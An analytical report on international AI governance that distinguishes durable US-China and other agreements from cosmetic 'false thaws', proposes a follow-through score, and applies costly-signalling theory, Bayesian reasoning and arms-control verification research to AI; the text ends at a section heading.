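# False thaws in international AI governance: telling durable agreements from cosmetic ones

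## What a false thaw is and how follow-through can be scored

A thaw is a period in which rival governments announce that they will cooperate on something they had been contesting or ignoring. It is a false thaw if they do not then change their behaviour in the way the announcement implied. Governments have made many such announcements about artificial intelligence since 2023. They have signed summit declarations, opened dialogues between officials and, in September 2026, promised an incident channel through which one government would warn another of a serious AI accident or misuse.

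A real thaw and a false one can look the same on the day they are announced and quite different a year later. On 21 December 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body to look after their new agreements on nuclear weapons. Under their one-page *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), each side names a commissioner and a deputy, with staff, and the commission meets at least twice a year and writes its own rules. The two sides signed those rules on 30 May 1973 and had held two full sessions by the end of that year, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). The first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, ended without decisions or a joint statement, China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported. The two governments seem not to have met for this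 dialogue again before they agreed on a new round in May 2026.

A government that eases an export control because of a false thaw gets nothing in return, and one that dismisses a real thaw may wait years for another. The difference also matters to AI companies, which plan around the rules they expect, and to funders and researchers, who have to decide which dialogues deserve years of money and work.

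### Three kinds of false thaw

The definition is about conduct. It leaves open why the conduct stayed the same, and the reasons differ enough to leave different evidence behind.

Governments make some promises they never meant to keep. They want a friendly summit or a few quiet months, and cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice from its maker, is enough to get them. The early signs are mostly absences: no official gets the job, no money moves, nobody fixes a date for the next meeting, and the disputed activity goes on at its old pace. The American papers on the 1972 commission show the opposite. Soon after the signing, US defence secretary Laird asked President Nixon to appoint a commissioner, a deputy and a staff without delay. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, he argued that quick action would have "maximum political impact on the USSR" and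 pointed to compliance questions that were already waiting. Quick staffing doesn't prove sincerity, since Laird partly wanted to make an impression, but it does use up officials' time, unlike warm language.

Other governments mean what they promise and drop it later. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, interviewed American officials about how they choose the form of a deal. One official from the Environmental Protection Agency said the agency prefers non-binding deals because it would be free to stop if its funding were cut. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe a school of scholars who attribute most broken promises to causes of this sort: vague texts, states' inability to do what they signed, and economic and social changes outside anyone's control. When a government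 starts to keep a promise and then stops, an outsider can try to match the date it stopped to a budget, an election or a crisis. If it stops within weeks, it may be impossible to tell whether anyone ever meant the promise. Diplomats may also mean a promise that the president's staff have already given up on.

Governments can also keep a promise fully and change nothing, because the promise required nothing new. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival district that kept its funding. She finds few in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. In a treaty, the equivalent of musical difficulty is depth, which is how far the treaty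 requires a party to depart from what it would have done anyway.

The same article uses a model to show why governments tend to choose the easy part. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other can return to high tariffs for a while. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from complying, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. With future gains discounted at 5 per cent a period, a cut of 5 per cent needs a threat of two periods of punishment. Even a threat to punish for ever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. Governments that can't threaten much can therefore sustain only shallow deals, which they will probably keep. These deals show full compliance but no change in the existing trend, so anyone who checks only compliance will miss the problem.

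### What each form of announcement binds a government to

The weakest form is a readout, one government's published account of a meeting, which the other side may not have agreed to. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 September that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Beijing had not said whether it accepted, so the proposal did not yet commit China to anything.

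Matching readouts rank a step higher, because each government has told its own public roughly the same thing. Five days after Stanciuc's report, *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced that both countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Readouts of the same meeting can also differ. After the 2024 Geneva talks, Washington stressed its concern about Chinese misuse of AI, while Beijing stressed its protest against American restrictions (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). Even matching readouts may describe a text that outsiders cannot read. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their 2015 cybersecurity deal in separate accounts, and eight years later Bradley and colleagues noted that the agreement itself remained undisclosed.

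In a joint statement, both governments put their names to one text, so neither can later deny the words. It creates no legal obligation. A multilateral declaration is a joint statement with more signatories, and it usually has no more legal force. It could be ranked higher because more governments can complain about a breach, but a text that thirty governments can all accept may require little of any of them. Bradley and colleagues also collected more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements. Agreements in this large middle group, which includes the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, often have articles, termination clauses and even dispute procedures, but they are still not legally binding.

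In US law, an executive agreement is a binding international agreement that the president concludes either on presidential authority alone or with the approval of Congress by ordinary legislation. The legal test, set out in federal regulations (eCFR), is whether the parties intend to be legally bound and not merely to have a political effect. A ratified treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. International law treats the two alike. The treaty's extra weight comes from its domestic support, which the other side can judge from the Senate vote.

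Wording is a poor guide to whether a text is binding. In a submission to the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and codifies international law, the United States said that it reserves "shall" and "agree" for binding texts and does not call a non-binding text an "agreement". But Bradley and colleagues found "shall" in 45 per cent of the formal non-binding agreements in their collection, and "agreement" in 46 per cent of the joint statements. Titles can also make a binding text look non-binding. "Memorandum of understanding" is a common name for a non-binding document, yet the 1972 memorandum uses "shall" in four of its six articles.

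Governments seem to think that a stronger form makes an agreement more reliable. When George W. Bush offered Russia a non-binding deal on weapons reductions, Vladimir Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure that the United States was committed. Some statistical evidence also suggests that stronger forms last longer. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* followed 7,966 American agreements reported between 1982 and 2012 and estimated that a typical treaty had a 15 per cent chance of going out of force within the period, against 50 per cent for a typical executive agreement.

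Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that this treats every expiry as a failure, although many agreements are designed to end. The 1962 coffee agreement ran for a limited time, and its members renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, so cooperation continued as each text lapsed. A treaty without an end date may last because it is vague and requires little. Koremenos reads several human rights treaties that the United States has ratified this way. The objection seems right, and it limits the ranking's usefulness, because an agreement's form shows what a government has bound itself to in law but is a much weaker guide to the agreement's depth.

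A non-binding agreement is not necessarily a false thaw either. The Obama administration kept the Iran deal non-binding largely because Congress would not have approved it. An antitrust official at the US Justice Department told Bradley and colleagues that non-binding deals are "trust-building exercises", which the department uses with countries such as China and Russia before considering firmer ones.

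### Scoring what happened next

The follow-through level is a score from 0 to 4 for what happened after an announcement, whatever its form. The right-hand column applies each level to a hypothetical AI incident channel.

| Level | What happened | For an incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing further happened | No second meeting, no working line |
| 1 | The parties met again as promised | Officials held the follow-up round |
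| 2 | They produced a named body, text or procedure | Both sides named contact points and wrote down what triggers a warning |
| 3 | A party changed its conduct in a way outsiders can check | One government sent a warning after a real accident, and both later confirmed it |
| 4 | The change outlived a crisis or a change of government | Warnings still went through after a new president took office |

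Each episode is scored at 12 and 24 months after the announcement, based on the highest level reached by that date. Because the second score cannot be lower than the first, scorers must note when a body has stopped meeting. Level 4 requires a level 3 change that has survived a crisis or a change of government. An agreement that has faced neither stays at level 3, which may only mean that it has not been tested yet.

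The Standing Consultative Commission scores 2 at 12 months, for its signed rules. In July 1974 the two governments signed two protocols, worked out by the commission, on how to dismantle and replace missile launchers. These are also procedures, so on this record the score is still 2 at 24 months. Showing that the launchers were dismantled would take separate evidence. Nixon resigned in August 1974, and the commission opened its next session on 24 September. That continuity is a good sign, but a score of 4 also requires a change in conduct.

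This report does not score episodes less than 12 months old. That excludes the US-China incident channel of September 2026, which would be easy to mark down too soon. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent's account of an upcoming dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert line. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the line or what would follow an alert. The channel was then less than eight weeks old, an age at which the 1972 commission had not yet held its first session.

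The score measures how far governments went, which differs slightly from whether they kept their promises. Two governments that promised only to meet again, and did, have kept their word at level 1. Calling that a false thaw makes sense only if they presented the meeting as the start of something larger. New names for talks also make follow-through harder to score. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the September 2026 talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. A new forum should count towards an older announcement only if at least one of the governments says it continues the older one.

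### Where the method is weak

The cases are few, and they aren't independent, since the same handful of governments make most of the announcements. This makes it hard to estimate how informative a sign is. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the sign appears before durable agreements than before cosmetic ones. Suppose a sign came before three of four durable agreements and two of eight cosmetic ones. The ratio is 75 per cent over 25 per cent, or 3. If one of those three durable agreements is disputed and rescored as cosmetic, the shares become two of three and three of nine, and the ratio drops to 2.

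Hindsight is harder to correct for. Anyone who knows that a dialogue ended will find signs of failure in its first communiqué. The best way to correct for this is to read what people wrote at the time. In 2024, for example, the blog Geopolitechs took the warm readouts from Geneva as a sign that a second round was likely, which was reasonable given the evidence then available.

Some compliance is secret, which lowers scores. The 1972 commission's rules made its proceedings private, and according to the American account, the privacy made the exchanges franker. A newspaper reader in 1974 would not have seen most of its work. The problem extends beyond arms control. Bradley and colleagues had to file 23 freedom-of-information requests to find non-binding agreements made by their own government, and they sued three departments. A low score therefore means that outsiders could see no follow-through,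 which is weaker evidence that none happened when the talks are between security officials.

The hardest part of scoring is knowing what would have happened without the agreement. A government that was already building an AI testing institute can sign a declaration promising one, open it on schedule and receive a 3 it doesn't deserve. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing later conduct with either the state of affairs on the day of signing or a projection of the trend in the years before it, though they call both baselines crude. The projection is especially unreliable for AI, because the technology and the policies around it change so much from year to year that there is hardly a trend to extend. A 3 is therefore best read as meaning that conduct changed after the announcement, not necessarily because of it.

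## Why some signals of cooperation carry information and others do not

A government usually has to respond to a rival's announcement within weeks, but it takes a year or two to find out whether the rival follows through. Until then, the government can only ask whether a rival with no intention of cooperating would have made the same announcement. If so, even a warm announcement is weak evidence that the rival intends to cooperate.

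### Why insincere governments sign too

Cheap talk is the clearest case of a signal that carries no information. As Yarhi-Milo summarises the standard argument, observers should ignore an action that requires no sacrifice, because a benign government and a malign one could equally well take it. Both want the calm that a friendly statement can bring, and the malign one may want it more. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival. A peaceful American government would want to reassure those rivals, but so would an aggressive one, because it would need them to stay calm until the AI was ready.

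Signing is also safer than refusing for an insincere government, because if every sincere government signs, a refusal reveals its insincerity. Both kinds therefore sign, which game theorists call pooling. An act carries information about sincerity only if one kind of government is more willing to perform it than the other.

Some scholars give talk more weight. Robert Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that costless statements can carry information, because a threat may change how others see the state that makes it. The threatened state may arm or look for allies, and only a fairly resolved government will accept that risk. The argument seems weaker for promises to cooperate. A friendly statement rarely provokes the government that receives it, although it may annoy allies or hawks at home. Patell and Guest class private assurances as cheap talk, but they think that consistent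 messages over a long period are at least noisy evidence, and that diplomacy gives governments a place to negotiate costlier steps.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, separated two kinds of evidence about intentions in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a message, such as a speech or a communiqué, which a deceiver can send as easily as an honest party. An index is behaviour that observers trust because it is hard to fake. A profile of Jervis, *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, explains that faking an index would either cost too much or go against something basic about the actor. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives the example of warships. Navies could once disguise a metal warship as a merchant vessel, but the alterations made it worse at fighting, so a ship's appearance was a fairly reliable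 index of its purpose. An index can lose value once people know that others are watching it, as with Laird's hurry to staff the 1972 commission. Later scholars tend to use "signal" for both kinds of evidence and to distinguish cheap signals from costly ones.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) divides costly signals into two types. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty that they will suffer only if they break their word. The usual example is a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning, and scholars call this punishment an audience cost. Leaders sink costs when they use up resources that they cannot recover, whatever they do later. Fearon's example is mobilising troops, though Slantchev argues that military actions do both at once, because they use up resources immediately and also make backing down more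 damaging.

Suppose a leader would gain 5 by breaking an agreement. If the leader's hands are tied, so that breaking it would lose them 8 in support at home, they will keep it, and so will a successor who never liked it but faces the same voters. If the leader has instead spent 8 in advance, that money is gone either way, and breaking the agreement still brings 5. The spending showed only that the leader cared enough to spend. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this difference between a commitment and a signal, which scholars had often confused. The difference matters for durability because tied hands can keep an agreement in place after enthusiasm for it has gone.

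Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either type of signal. But real audiences are less dependable than those in the model, and punishing a leader for an empty threat is different from punishing one for breaking a promise to a rival. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Chinese leaders may find it even harder to tie their hands in public. Slantchev describes a common view that democratic leaders signal better because their opponents can openly contest their actions.

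### How large a concession has to be

A larger concession is not always a better signal. In Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance (2000), two states are each unsure whether the other wants to cooperate or to take advantage. One can start with a concession, which has to be large enough that an exploiter would not make it just to win trust, but small enough that a sincere state can risk getting nothing in return. Kydd's central result is that reassurance works if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

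A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the limits come from. Suppose the other side responds well to a concession half the time. A sincere state values the cooperation that follows at 10, so it expects to gain 5 and will give up anything less than that. An exploiter values the chance to cheat a trusting partner at 6, so it expects to gain 3 and will give up no more than that. A concession of 4 separates them because only the sincere state would make it. If the chance of a good response drops to 20 per cent, the sincere state will give up at most 2 and the exploiter at most 1.2. Neither would then make a concession of 4, but a concession of 1.5 would still separate them. Very suspicious governments may therefore need to start with small concessions, even though these look unimpressive.

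The range can also disappear. If the exploiter stood to gain 40 from being trusted, and the other side responded well half the time, it would give up as much as 20 to send the signal. A sincere state would never give up that much. Patell and Guest think powerful AI could create this situation. The more a government could gain by waiting and then cheating, the more it will give up to look harmless.

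Scholars disagree about how often a suitable concession exists. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, contrast offensive realists, who think states have to assume the worst about each other, with those who think two well-meaning states should always be able to find a signal of the right size.

### How far a sign should move belief

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a signal should change a government's estimate of its rival's commitment. In a hypothetical case, a government sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival is committed to cooperating. Committed rivals sign a joint statement in 90 per cent of cases and uncommitted ones in 80 per cent. Committed rivals accept inspections in 50 per cent of cases and uncommitted ones in 5 per cent. Nobody has measured the real percentages.

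In a group of 100 such rivals, 20 would be committed and 80 uncommitted. Eighteen of the committed rivals would sign the statement, but so would 64 of the uncommitted ones, so only about 22 per cent of the 82 signatories would be committed. A signature therefore raises the probability that a rival is committed by about two percentage points, from 20 per cent. Accepting inspections is much stronger evidence. Ten committed rivals would accept them and only four uncommitted ones would, which raises the probability to 10 in 14, or about 71 per cent.

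The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more quickly. It is 90/80, or 1.125, for the statement and 50/5, or 10, for inspections. The starting odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 10 gives odds of 10 to 4, or a probability of 71 per cent, as before.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that only 5 per cent of uncommitted rivals would accept inspections. If 20 per cent did, 16 of them would accept alongside the ten committed ones, and belief that a rival who accepts is committed would rise only to 38 per cent. Unfortunately, this rate is also the number that outsiders are least likely to know, because insincere governments try to appear sincere.

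Five signed statements would raise belief that a rival will cooperate to about 31 per cent if each were independent evidence. But whatever led the rival to sign the first will usually lead it to sign the others, so the increase should usually be smaller.

Unlike acceptances, refusals of the statement and of inspections are about equally informative on these numbers. Two committed rivals and 16 uncommitted ones decline to sign the statement, so belief that a rival is committed falls to 11 per cent after a refusal. Ten committed rivals and 76 uncommitted ones turn down inspections, so belief falls to about 12 per cent. Refusing inspections is not a worse sign because half of the committed rivals also refuse them, and they may have good reasons.

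### Why willing governments refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, cannot fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state that wants to prove it is not arming can let the other side inspect. The paper argues that states don't do this because inspectors would see other things as well.

In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. A deal has to meet two conditions. The first is transparency: the chance of catching a cheat must be high enough to make cheating unattractive. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the condition is

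[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value that the deal creates, which is the most the cheater can forfeit. G is what the cheater would gain from new weapons, compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the expected loss, because the other side always learns of a successful effort and detects an unsuccessful one with probability τ. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

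With S at 2, G at 10 and k at 0.3, a 10 per cent chance of success requires a detection rate of about 28 per cent. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the required rate rises to about 81 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a technology that a state can develop quickly needs much closer monitoring.

The second condition is security. Inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information to attack or arm than keep the deal. If transparency requires more openness than security allows, no deal is possible, even if both governments would be better off with one. Without the security problem, the two states in the model can always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they can open up until cheating is easy to catch.

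Iraq in the 1990s shows how the problem can mislead observers. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies took the lack of direct evidence as a sign of skilful hiding, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Iraq was hardly a sincere partner, since it planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, but its obstruction was poor evidence that it had the weapons.

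The great powers ran into the same difficulty between the world wars. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because it feared exposing its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the building of large warships, which each navy could check by spying on the others, without admitting inspectors.

Inspections reveal more about some countries than about others. Where the press is free and private firms own the sites, inspectors learn little that outsiders could not find out. A government that keeps more secrets and runs the sites itself has more to lose. For AI, this suggests that a Chinese refusal to admit inspectors would be weaker evidence of bad intentions than an American one, and that an offer of equal access could seem fair to the US government but lopsided to the Chinese government.

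### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe trace both conditions to two features of the technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when military and civilian versions look alike, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

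They applied these measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed character over time, which gave 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements with few obstacles from the technology. | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. States often reached agreements and relied on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
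| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements emerged, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and modern drones. Agreements almost never emerged. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". The one agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Space technology moved into this corner during the 1970s, as satellites took on more uses and civilian spacecraft became able to dock with other objects, which meant that a craft built to repair satellites could also wreck them. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that they would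 never use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way to prove it.

Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by physical appearance, the path of development, patterns of deployment and the speed of conversion from civilian to military use. Software has no shape that a satellite could photograph. The development paths also overlap. According to Patell and Guest, the US government has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million for military AI to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which also sell to the public. Vaynman and Volpe expect any clues about a system's final use to lie deep in its code. Conversion can also be fast. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

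Integration is also high. Armed forces and businesses are adopting AI for many tasks, and an extra copy of a model costs little. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will meet "insurmountable challenges". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) supports negotiation but judges that military AI is probably harder to verify than biological weapons.

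"Insurmountable" may be too strong. Vaynman and Volpe left technologies that merely improve other weapons out of their data, partly because states gain little from limiting them and including them would have made the theory look stronger. Yet they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind, so their forecast extends beyond the cases they studied. A technology's position in the table can also change. A proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed in 1964, when American intelligence could not easily tell Soviet missiles from space rockets. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the rockets had grown larger, so the two governments could agree on limits without inspectors.

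How hard an agreement is to verify also depends on what it covers. If an agreement banned military AI but allowed civilian AI, inspectors would have to distinguish the two. They would not have to do so for a limit on the size of all training runs, provided that governments could find the data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed but makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It treats the race to superintelligence as one in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. If that is right, leaders have less temptation to cheat, and imperfect monitoring might be enough. If leaders instead believe the winner would dominate everyone else, they will be much more tempted to cheat, and the agreement will need stricter monitoring. Leaders' beliefs about what the winner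 would gain probably matter more than the details of inspection.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments facing a technology like AI should limit behaviour rather than capabilities. Outsiders can observe what a state does with a system without inspecting the system itself, though they can respond only after the harm is done. An incident channel fits this approach because a warning about an accident reveals much less than an inspection would. A government therefore risks little by agreeing to one, so the agreement alone is weak evidence of commitment. Sending a warning through the channel would be better evidence, since the government would be admitting a failure to a rival.

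### Four kinds of cost, applied to AI

Inspections are only one costly signal, and governments have others that reveal less. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists several for AI. It uses the four kinds of cost in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021), which adds instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's pair. Instalment costs are those the sender is bound to keep paying in the future. Reducible costs are paid at once, but the sender can partly recover them, depending on what it does later.

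| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Can later conduct change the cost? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Testbeds and other large testing facilities |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Tools to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
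| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the sender can recover part of it | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

The list is useful, but an expensive act is informative only if it is harder for an insincere government to bear than for a sincere one. Some of the examples do poorly on this test, because a government that wants to win an AI race also needs testing facilities and may value interpretable models, which are easier to fix. Chip accounting looks better, because an honest government and a cheating one would pay about the same for the software, but only the cheating one would have to worry about what the accounts showed. Most of its value as a signal therefore comes from what it exposes, which again raises the question of how much a government can safely reveal.

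Patell and Guest are more pessimistic about all four signals when the sender stands to gain overwhelming power. Sunk and instalment costs fall on the sender whatever it does later, so they give it no reason to hold back once it has the advantage. Tied hands help only if somebody can still punish a broken promise, and a dominant state might not care about the punishment. They think reducible costs are more promising, such as assets placed in escrow that the United States would lose if it broke its word, but these would have to outweigh everything it could gain by cheating. They call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a signal may reveal what current officials want, but later officials may want something else.

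These arguments are persuasive for the extreme case they address, but most AI agreements since 2023 cover much smaller things, such as meetings, tests and warnings. There is less to gain from cheating on these, so an ordinary sacrifice may be enough to separate the sincere from the insincere. Type shift still affects small agreements, since elections and reshuffles happen whatever the stakes.

### Who is sending the signal

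All of these models represent a state as a single actor with one set of intentions. In AI, companies do much of the important work, and CSET warns that their interests may diverge from those of their home governments. Companies may also regard different things as sacrifices. If an American company delays a new AI model, officials in Beijing could see the delay as a commercial setback, a safety decision or a US government policy, and they would draw a different conclusion from each. Ministries within one government can also pursue different policies. A foreign ministry can promise cooperation in the same month that a trade ministry tightens export controls, and both may be acting in good faith.

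Patell and Guest reply that the gap between companies and states matters less than it seems. Governments can buy what companies build, and governments and companies may grow closer. Rivals may also assume a close link where none exists. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind, the developer of the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. CSET's summary of *Decoding Intentions* adds that companies and governments can send a stronger signal when their words and actions match.

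The reply is only partly convincing, because Chinese officials may hold the US government responsible for what American companies do and still misread the companies' motives. A company could then undermine a promise that the government intended to keep. It would help if the government and companies sent matching messages, but that requires coordination that competing companies may resist.

Observers can avoid some of these problems by asking who controls the promised conduct. If a government promises that its companies will test models before release, a diplomat's speech is weak evidence. A licensing rule, which CSET also lists as a sunk cost, is stronger evidence because it gives officials power over the companies, which will usually fight the rule if it is strict. For a promise about export controls, the stronger evidence is an order from the ministry that issues the licences.

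## Experiments and archive studies of how signals are read

Signalling theory describes what a careful observer should conclude from a rival's actions. Actual observers may overlook a sacrifice the rival has made, or trust a leader because a meeting went well. Researchers can control the signal in an experiment, but the participants are mostly members of the public. Archives show what real officials thought, but so much was happening at once that it is hard to tell which signal mattered.

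### How large a cost people notice

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, which added instalment and reducible costs to the theory, also tested all four kinds of cost. In December 2017 Quek recruited 1,707 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read that Country X and Country Z were disputing territory, and that X had threatened war unless Z withdrew. They also read how costly the threat was to X, on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly). Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at random to 0, 2 or 10, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

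| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost raised the average rating by 0.85 points over a costless threat, and firmly tied hands raised it by 0.46. Instalment costs raised it by 0.35, which could easily be due to chance. Reducible costs, which X would get back by carrying out the threat, had the largest effect, at 1.84 points, and were the only kind that helped when the cost was low.

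For the other three kinds, a cost of 2 was no better than no cost at all. Participants knew that the scale went up to 10, so they may have taken a low cost as a sign that X was unwilling to bear a higher one. In Kydd's model, very suspicious governments may have to begin with small concessions, but this result suggests that the other side may give them no credit for these.

The advantage of reducible costs is less certain than it looks. A cost of zero means the same thing in all four experiments, yet the average rating for a costless threat ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Wording alone therefore seems to have moved ratings by 1.34 points, more than a high cost did in three of the experiments. At a cost of 10, reducible costs and tied hands scored almost the same. Ratings can be compared fairly safely within a row of the table, but not between rows.

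In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 per cent of participants who read about a costless threat still found it credible.

These findings all concern threats, and promises may work differently. The threats a strong state makes are often too costly for a weak one, but a hostile state can usually be friendly about things it cares little about without giving up much. The participants also judged fictional countries with no history, and the experimenter told them exactly what the signal had cost, which real governments argue about. It may matter less that the participants were ordinary people, because Quek cites an earlier study in which a very senior group responded to costly signals much as the public did.

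### Why the same signal can divide its audience

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals did most to change the minds of people who had needed the least reassurance, so opinion became more divided. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and find fault with evidence that doesn't.

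The inspections example from the previous section shows how this differs from Bayes' rule. With a likelihood ratio of 10, a dove who sees a 50 per cent chance that the rival is committed should move to 91 per cent when the rival accepts inspections, and a hawk who starts at 20 per cent should move to 71 per cent. The gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 20. If the hawk gives the inspections no weight and stays at 20 per cent, the gap grows to 71 points.

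But a growing gap doesn't prove that anyone is biased. With a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who starts at 50 per cent should move to 75, and someone who starts at 5 per cent should move only to 14. The gap grows from 45 points to 61, though both reasoned correctly. Hawks may also think that insincere governments accept inspections quite often, in which case seeing a government accept them should change their estimate less.

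The Iran deal was also a partisan dispute in the United States, and many participants had probably already heard their party's view of it. Officials have loyalties too, but they can read secret intelligence, and some meet the people they are judging.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Yarhi-Milo's 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary* studies how officials used both kinds of information. It covers British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. It draws on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports.

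Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers judge a rival's long-term intentions. The first is that they look at the size of its armed forces. The second is that they look at costly actions, such as joining a treaty or withdrawing from a war. The third, Yarhi-Milo's own, is selective attention: leaders notice what fits their expectations and what is vivid, especially their own meetings with the other side, while intelligence agencies rely on what they are best at measuring, usually weapons. For each case, Yarhi-Milo checked when assessments changed and what reasons people gave at the time.

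Selective attention fitted the evidence best. In the late 1970s the American intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions, but all based their views on the military balance, and those that thought Soviet forces were stronger expected more aggression. Carter's advisers argued about Soviet conduct instead. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw the Soviet interventions in Africa and Afghanistan as part of a drive to expand, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was merely taking opportunities. Even the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, said he had to allow that Carter might understand the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev better than the agency did, because Carter had met him. Yarhi-Milo told Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, that leaders' intuition sometimes has more effect than intelligence reports.

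The theory is better at explaining past judgements than at predicting new ones. It implies that hawks will accept reassurance later than doves but, as Yarhi-Milo concedes, cannot predict when. The most vivid events, such as invasions, were often also the most costly, so it is hard to tell which quality changed people's minds. The British comparison is weaker than the American ones because the Foreign Office, not the military chiefs, was responsible for political intelligence. All the observers worked for Western democracies, so the findings may not apply to officials in Beijing.

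Some scholars doubt that anyone can read intentions well. Sebastian Rosato argued this about great powers, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied in *Correspondence*. Yarhi-Milo avoids the problem by not asking whether the observers were right. For someone judging an agreement, though, the rival's conduct matters more than its motives, and an observer can be right about one and wrong about the other.

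### How American officials misread Gorbachev

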